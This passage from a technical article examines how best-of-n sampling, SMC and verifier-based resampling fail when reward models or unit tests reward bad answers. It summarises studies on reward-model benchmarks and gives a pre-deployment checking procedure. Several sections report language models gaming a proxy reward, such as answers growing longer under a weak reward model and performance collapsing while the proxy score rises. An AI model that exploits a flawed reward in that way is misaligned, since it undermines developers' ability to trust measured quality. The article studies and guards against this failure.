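Pruning makes a false high scorer more likely to be returned if the scorer already favours such answers early on. Suppose every false high scorer has a recognisable first half, which the base model writes 10 per cent of the time, and a particular second half, which follows that first half 10 per cent of the time, so e is still 0.01. If the scorer rates these first halves above all others, picking the best of 23 first halves and then the best of 23 continuations of it returns a false high scorer 83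 per cent of the time. Best-of-23 on complete answers generates the same amount of text and returns one 21 per cent of the time.

SMC can recover, because its later weights divide out the early scores, but it needs more particles. In one example, λ = 6.7, particles are resampled once, at the halfway point, and no answer with the overrated opening is good. If the scorer gives that opening the same score as a finished false high scorer, 48 per cent of runs with 16 particles end without a good answer, compared with 21 per cent when scores are accurate. With enough particles, both versions approach the target's 82 per cent.

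### What reward-model benchmarks predict

The easiest way to judge the risk would be to check a reward model's score on a public benchmark. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built one, *RewardBench 2*, from 1,865 prompts, most of them with one right answer and three wrong ones. It measures how often a reward model ranks the right answer first. They also ran best-of-16 with 113 reward models on seven tasks, always with the same 8-billion-parameter base model. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and its average best-of-16 result was 0.87.

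The result is strong, but it covers only n = 16 and reward models of very different quality. In the example above, a reward model with e = 0.01 would rank a good answer above three random bad ones 97 per cent of the time, and one with e = 0.001 would do so 99.7 per cent of the time. The two look almost equally good on such a test, but at n = 500 the first succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time and the second 61 per cent.

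Benchmarks predict RLHF results less well. Malik and colleagues trained a model with 17 of the reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised the model's average score on nine tasks from 54.1 to about 60. But results were much worse when the reward model started from a different checkpoint than the model being trained, even within the Llama family, or had learned from different prompts. Some of the benchmark's top scorers failed this way. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a good reward model instead of using the model itself.

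Other studies found the same weakness. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with RLHF results among the top reward models. *R-Align* (2026) compares two reward models with similar benchmark accuracy. Training with either one steadily raised the proxy reward, but one trained model kept improving while the other's performance collapsed. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model mostly made the language model's answers longer, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable. That paper concludes that a reward model's vulnerability to reward hacking matters more than its RewardBench score.

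*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. Its ranking of reward models had a correlation of 0.26 with their ranking under best-of-n and 0.37 under PPO, while two other benchmarks reached at most 0.14. The reported correlations are all values that a ranking of six models can produce, so the sample was probably that small, in which case even 0.37 is indistinguishable from chance.

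Ranking accuracy is a weak predictor partly because it counts every mistake equally. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares a proxy that reverses the order of the best answers with one that reverses the order of the worst, and its theory attributes overoptimization mainly to errors among the best. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes accuracy measures that give more weight to the mistakes that harm training most. These measures usually track RLHF results better than plain accuracy does, but the correlation can still be weak.

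### How false positives limit repeated sampling

Many systems use a verifier that accepts or rejects each answer, such as a set of unit tests, and keep sampling until one passes. For a single problem, let s be the probability that a candidate passes and a the probability that it passes and is right. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the probability of returning a right answer within n attempts as

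(a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

The second factor is the probability that at least one answer passes, and a/s is the share of passing answers that are right. More attempts bring the result closer to a/s but never raise it above that.

Unlike best-of-n, this method never gets worse on a given problem as n grows. In the example with e = 0.01, accepting any answer that scores at least 0.9 and returning a random accepted one gives a good answer up to 91 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for the tilted target. But the threshold has to be right, because at 0.95 the system would accept only bad answers with falsely high scores.

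Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling on two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used each benchmark's original unit tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to determine which solutions were correct. Weaker models had a lower ceiling because more of their passing solutions were wrong. For many of these models, the ceiling was below the accuracy of a single answer from GPT-4o, so no number of attempts would have let them match it.

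They also asked how many attempts are worthwhile if a wrong program does harm. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models they tested, even with no penalty for computation. Easy problems produce a passing solution within a few attempts, so solutions that pass later come mostly from hard problems, where a larger share of passing solutions are wrong. If a wrong program does enough harm, the best number of attempts is zero.

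Iyengar replicated the link between ability and false positives with 17 models on HumanEval. Wrong programs passed the original tests 1.5 per cent of the time when Vicuna-7B wrote them and 31 per cent of the time when GPT-4o did. These rates seem to contradict Stroebl and colleagues only because they are shares of wrong programs, not of passing ones. A stronger model's passing programs can still be right more often. For example, if a weak model is right 10 per cent of the time and 2 per cent of its wrong programs pass, 85 per cent of its passing programs are right. For a strong model that is right 90 per cent of the time, with 30 per cent of its wrong programs passing, the figure is 97 per cent.

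If a system returns the top scorer instead, its accuracy approaches that of the very highest-scoring answers as n grows. Iyengar tested this with Weaver, which combines many weak verifiers into one score. Choosing the top Weaver score gave 86 to 93 per cent accuracy on MATH-500, compared with about 81 per cent for choosing among answers that a language model judge had accepted. On GPQA's science questions, it gave about 43 per cent, compared with 46 to 49 per cent for a single judge call per answer.

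Asking more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges, and taking the majority of nine judge calls changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points. On GPQA, the same vote added 4.8 points with 64 candidates. Without a verifier, majority voting can't be more accurate than the share of problems on which the most common answer is right, as *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains. For Llama-3-8B on MATH, Iyengar puts its accuracy at about 43 per cent, although 98 per cent of the problems had a right answer in the pool.

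### What a system can learn from labelled answers

Better labels could raise these ceilings, but only if the system can generalise from them. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, study when it can. In their setting, the base model gives a good answer with probability at least γ on every prompt. The learner knows a class of functions that contains the true reward, and it sees m prompts with k sampled answers each, all correctly labelled good or bad. It must pick a good answer from k new candidates for a new prompt.

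Learning is possible exactly when a quantity called the alignment dimension is finite. To define it, consider d pairs of answers, each pair to a single prompt, with one answer in each pair labeled good and the other bad. If the class of reward functions contains a match for every possible labeling, labels on some pairs give no information about the others. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which such a set of pairs exists.

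Even then, learning a good-or-bad reward function and then selecting with it can fail. Suppose answers are numbered 1 to 5, and those up to some cutoff are good, with a different cutoff for every prompt. If any candidate is good, the lowest-numbered one is. But a learned reward function has to predict the cutoff for each new prompt, and if the base model gives only the two answers on either side of it, the prediction will often be wrong. A numerical score that decreases as the answer's number increases would solve this example. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether numerical scores are enough in general.

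Their own method learns to compare answers by training on pairs with one good and one bad answer. It then compares every two of the k candidates and returns the one with the most wins. If all comparisons between a good and a bad candidate are right, the winner must be good. This guarantee needs very accurate comparisons when k is large, because the number of pairs grows like k². For γ = 0.1 and a failure rate of 5 per cent, the method needs 37 candidates and can misjudge only about one random pair in 27,000. The proxy in the example with e = 0.01 misranks one pair in 500.

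Hanneke and colleagues describe their labels as preference data, but annotators usually compare two answers without saying whether either is good. The researchers list learning from such comparisons as an open problem. Under the Bradley–Terry model, adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences, so comparisons alone can't show whether the best candidate is good enough to return. Setting an acceptance threshold therefore requires labels that indicate whether an answer is good.

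### A check before deployment

A developer can collect such labels on a few hundred prompts like those that users will send, and work through the following steps:

1. Draw a pool of answers to each prompt with the settings planned for deployment, and label the highest-scoring ones.
2. Compare the quality of answers in the top quantiles of the scores with the average.
3. Trace the true reward against n, and against λ if the method uses it.
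4. If the method scores partial answers, measure the ESS and the accuracy of the scores at each step.
5. Choose a stopping point on half of the prompts and test it on the other half.

To check the top-scoring answer at every n up to 64, an annotator needs to label only the answers that score higher than all earlier ones for the same prompt. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) point out in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* that the kth answer sets a new high score with probability 1/k, so 64 answers need fewer than five labels on average. The labels should come from careful checking. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that the measured accuracy of maths solutions was higher under automatic grading than under manual grading at every n, so an automatic grader can miss the errors that the labels are meant to catch.

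Generating enough answers is the larger part of the work. A 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one false high scorer requires about 300 answers at e = 0.01 and 3,000 at e = 0.001. Sarkar and Baichoo prove that any method guaranteed to estimate the whole curve up to n = 64 to within 3 points, with 95 per cent confidence, needs at least about 1,200 answers. With fewer, it can't rule out a rare top scorer that would change the result.

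**Top quantiles.** The slice of top-scoring answers that a developer checks has to match n, because best-of-n returns mostly answers from the top 1/n of scores. In the example with e = 0.01, 90 per cent of the top tenth are good, but none of the top hundredth are. A developer who checked only the top tenth would approve a system that fails at n = 500. Gui and colleagues also recommend plotting the logarithm of the share of wrong answers that score above each level. The line keeps getting steeper if the tail is light and flattens out if it is heavy.

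A developer who picks the highest point on a noisy curve of true reward against n will tend to pick one that is overestimated by chance, so the error bars have to hold for all values of n at once. For 100 questions and n up to 64, a standard design needs 192,000 answers to get such error bars down to ±3 points. Sarkar and Baichoo did this with 79,133 answers by returning to the same questions in every round. Differences between questions account for about three quarters of the variance at n = 64, and their method doesn't need extra answers to average this out. The developer can also use the same pool of answers to estimate the curve for λ, by labeling all the answers that carry substantial weight and averaging their true rewards with weights exp(λ r̂). The ESS indicates how reliable each point on that curve is.

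To check the scores at each step, the developer can take partial answers of several lengths, have the base model write several completions of each, and compare the completions' average exp(λ r̂) with the process reward model's estimate. Labelling completions of the highest-scoring partial answers is also worthwhile, because a score can correctly predict a high proxy reward even when the completed answers are bad.

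RLHF needs a different measurement. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) compares a new reward model with the current one by using about 16 answers to each of a few hundred prompts to calculate the covariance between a behaviour, such as length, and the change in score. A positive covariance predicts more of that behaviour. Replacing the behaviour with a measure of quality predicts whether quality will rise. The paper repeats the measurement during training because the forecast can become out of date. In the example with e = 0.01, the covariance between proxy and true reward is +0.08 for the base model but −0.02 for the tilted target at λ = 20.

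The table summarises what each result predicts.

| Result | Best-of-n | Soft best-of-n or SMC | Step-by-step search | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1/n of scores worse than average | A larger n will probably hurt | A large λ will hurt | Strong selection will hurt | Long training may reinforce the flaw |
| True reward peaks at some n | Stop there | Test λ separately | Test the budget separately | No direct prediction |
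| ESS close to 1 | Not relevant | λ no longer controls selection | Few distinct openings survive | Not relevant |
| Early scores favour bad openings | No effect | More particles needed | May fail before best-of-n does | No effect if only full answers are scored |

Only the best-of-n column has been tested directly on real models. Gui and colleagues measured quality among the top-scoring outputs on one part of the data, used it to choose a limit on n, and applied that limit to the rest. The measurement reliably predicted where the limit would help, although ordinary ranking accuracy predicted this about as well. The other columns are mostly inferred from the bounds. Experiments have found overconfident early scores and searches that perform worse than best-of-n, but nobody seems to have used measurements of the scores to forecast where a search would fail.

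The safest stopping point is the n whose error bar for accuracy has the highest lower end. If the bars extend 3 points either way, its true accuracy is at most about 6 points below the best. That n will often be small, since in half of Sarkar and Baichoo's 185 test cases, n = 10 was already within about 3 points of the best. Iyengar's planner chose settings from a pilot, typically of 32 answers per problem, and came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule he tested, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points somewhere. Forecasting beyond the pilot was harder. For top-score selection among software agents, the planner's model had an average error of 3.3 points, about twice that of a simple fitted curve.

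A reward model needs to be checked again when the base model changes. Iyengar compared wrong answers from two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using 19 reward models. With a fixed acceptance threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often with 16 of the reward models. When he reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90 per cent of its right answers passed, the difference disappeared.
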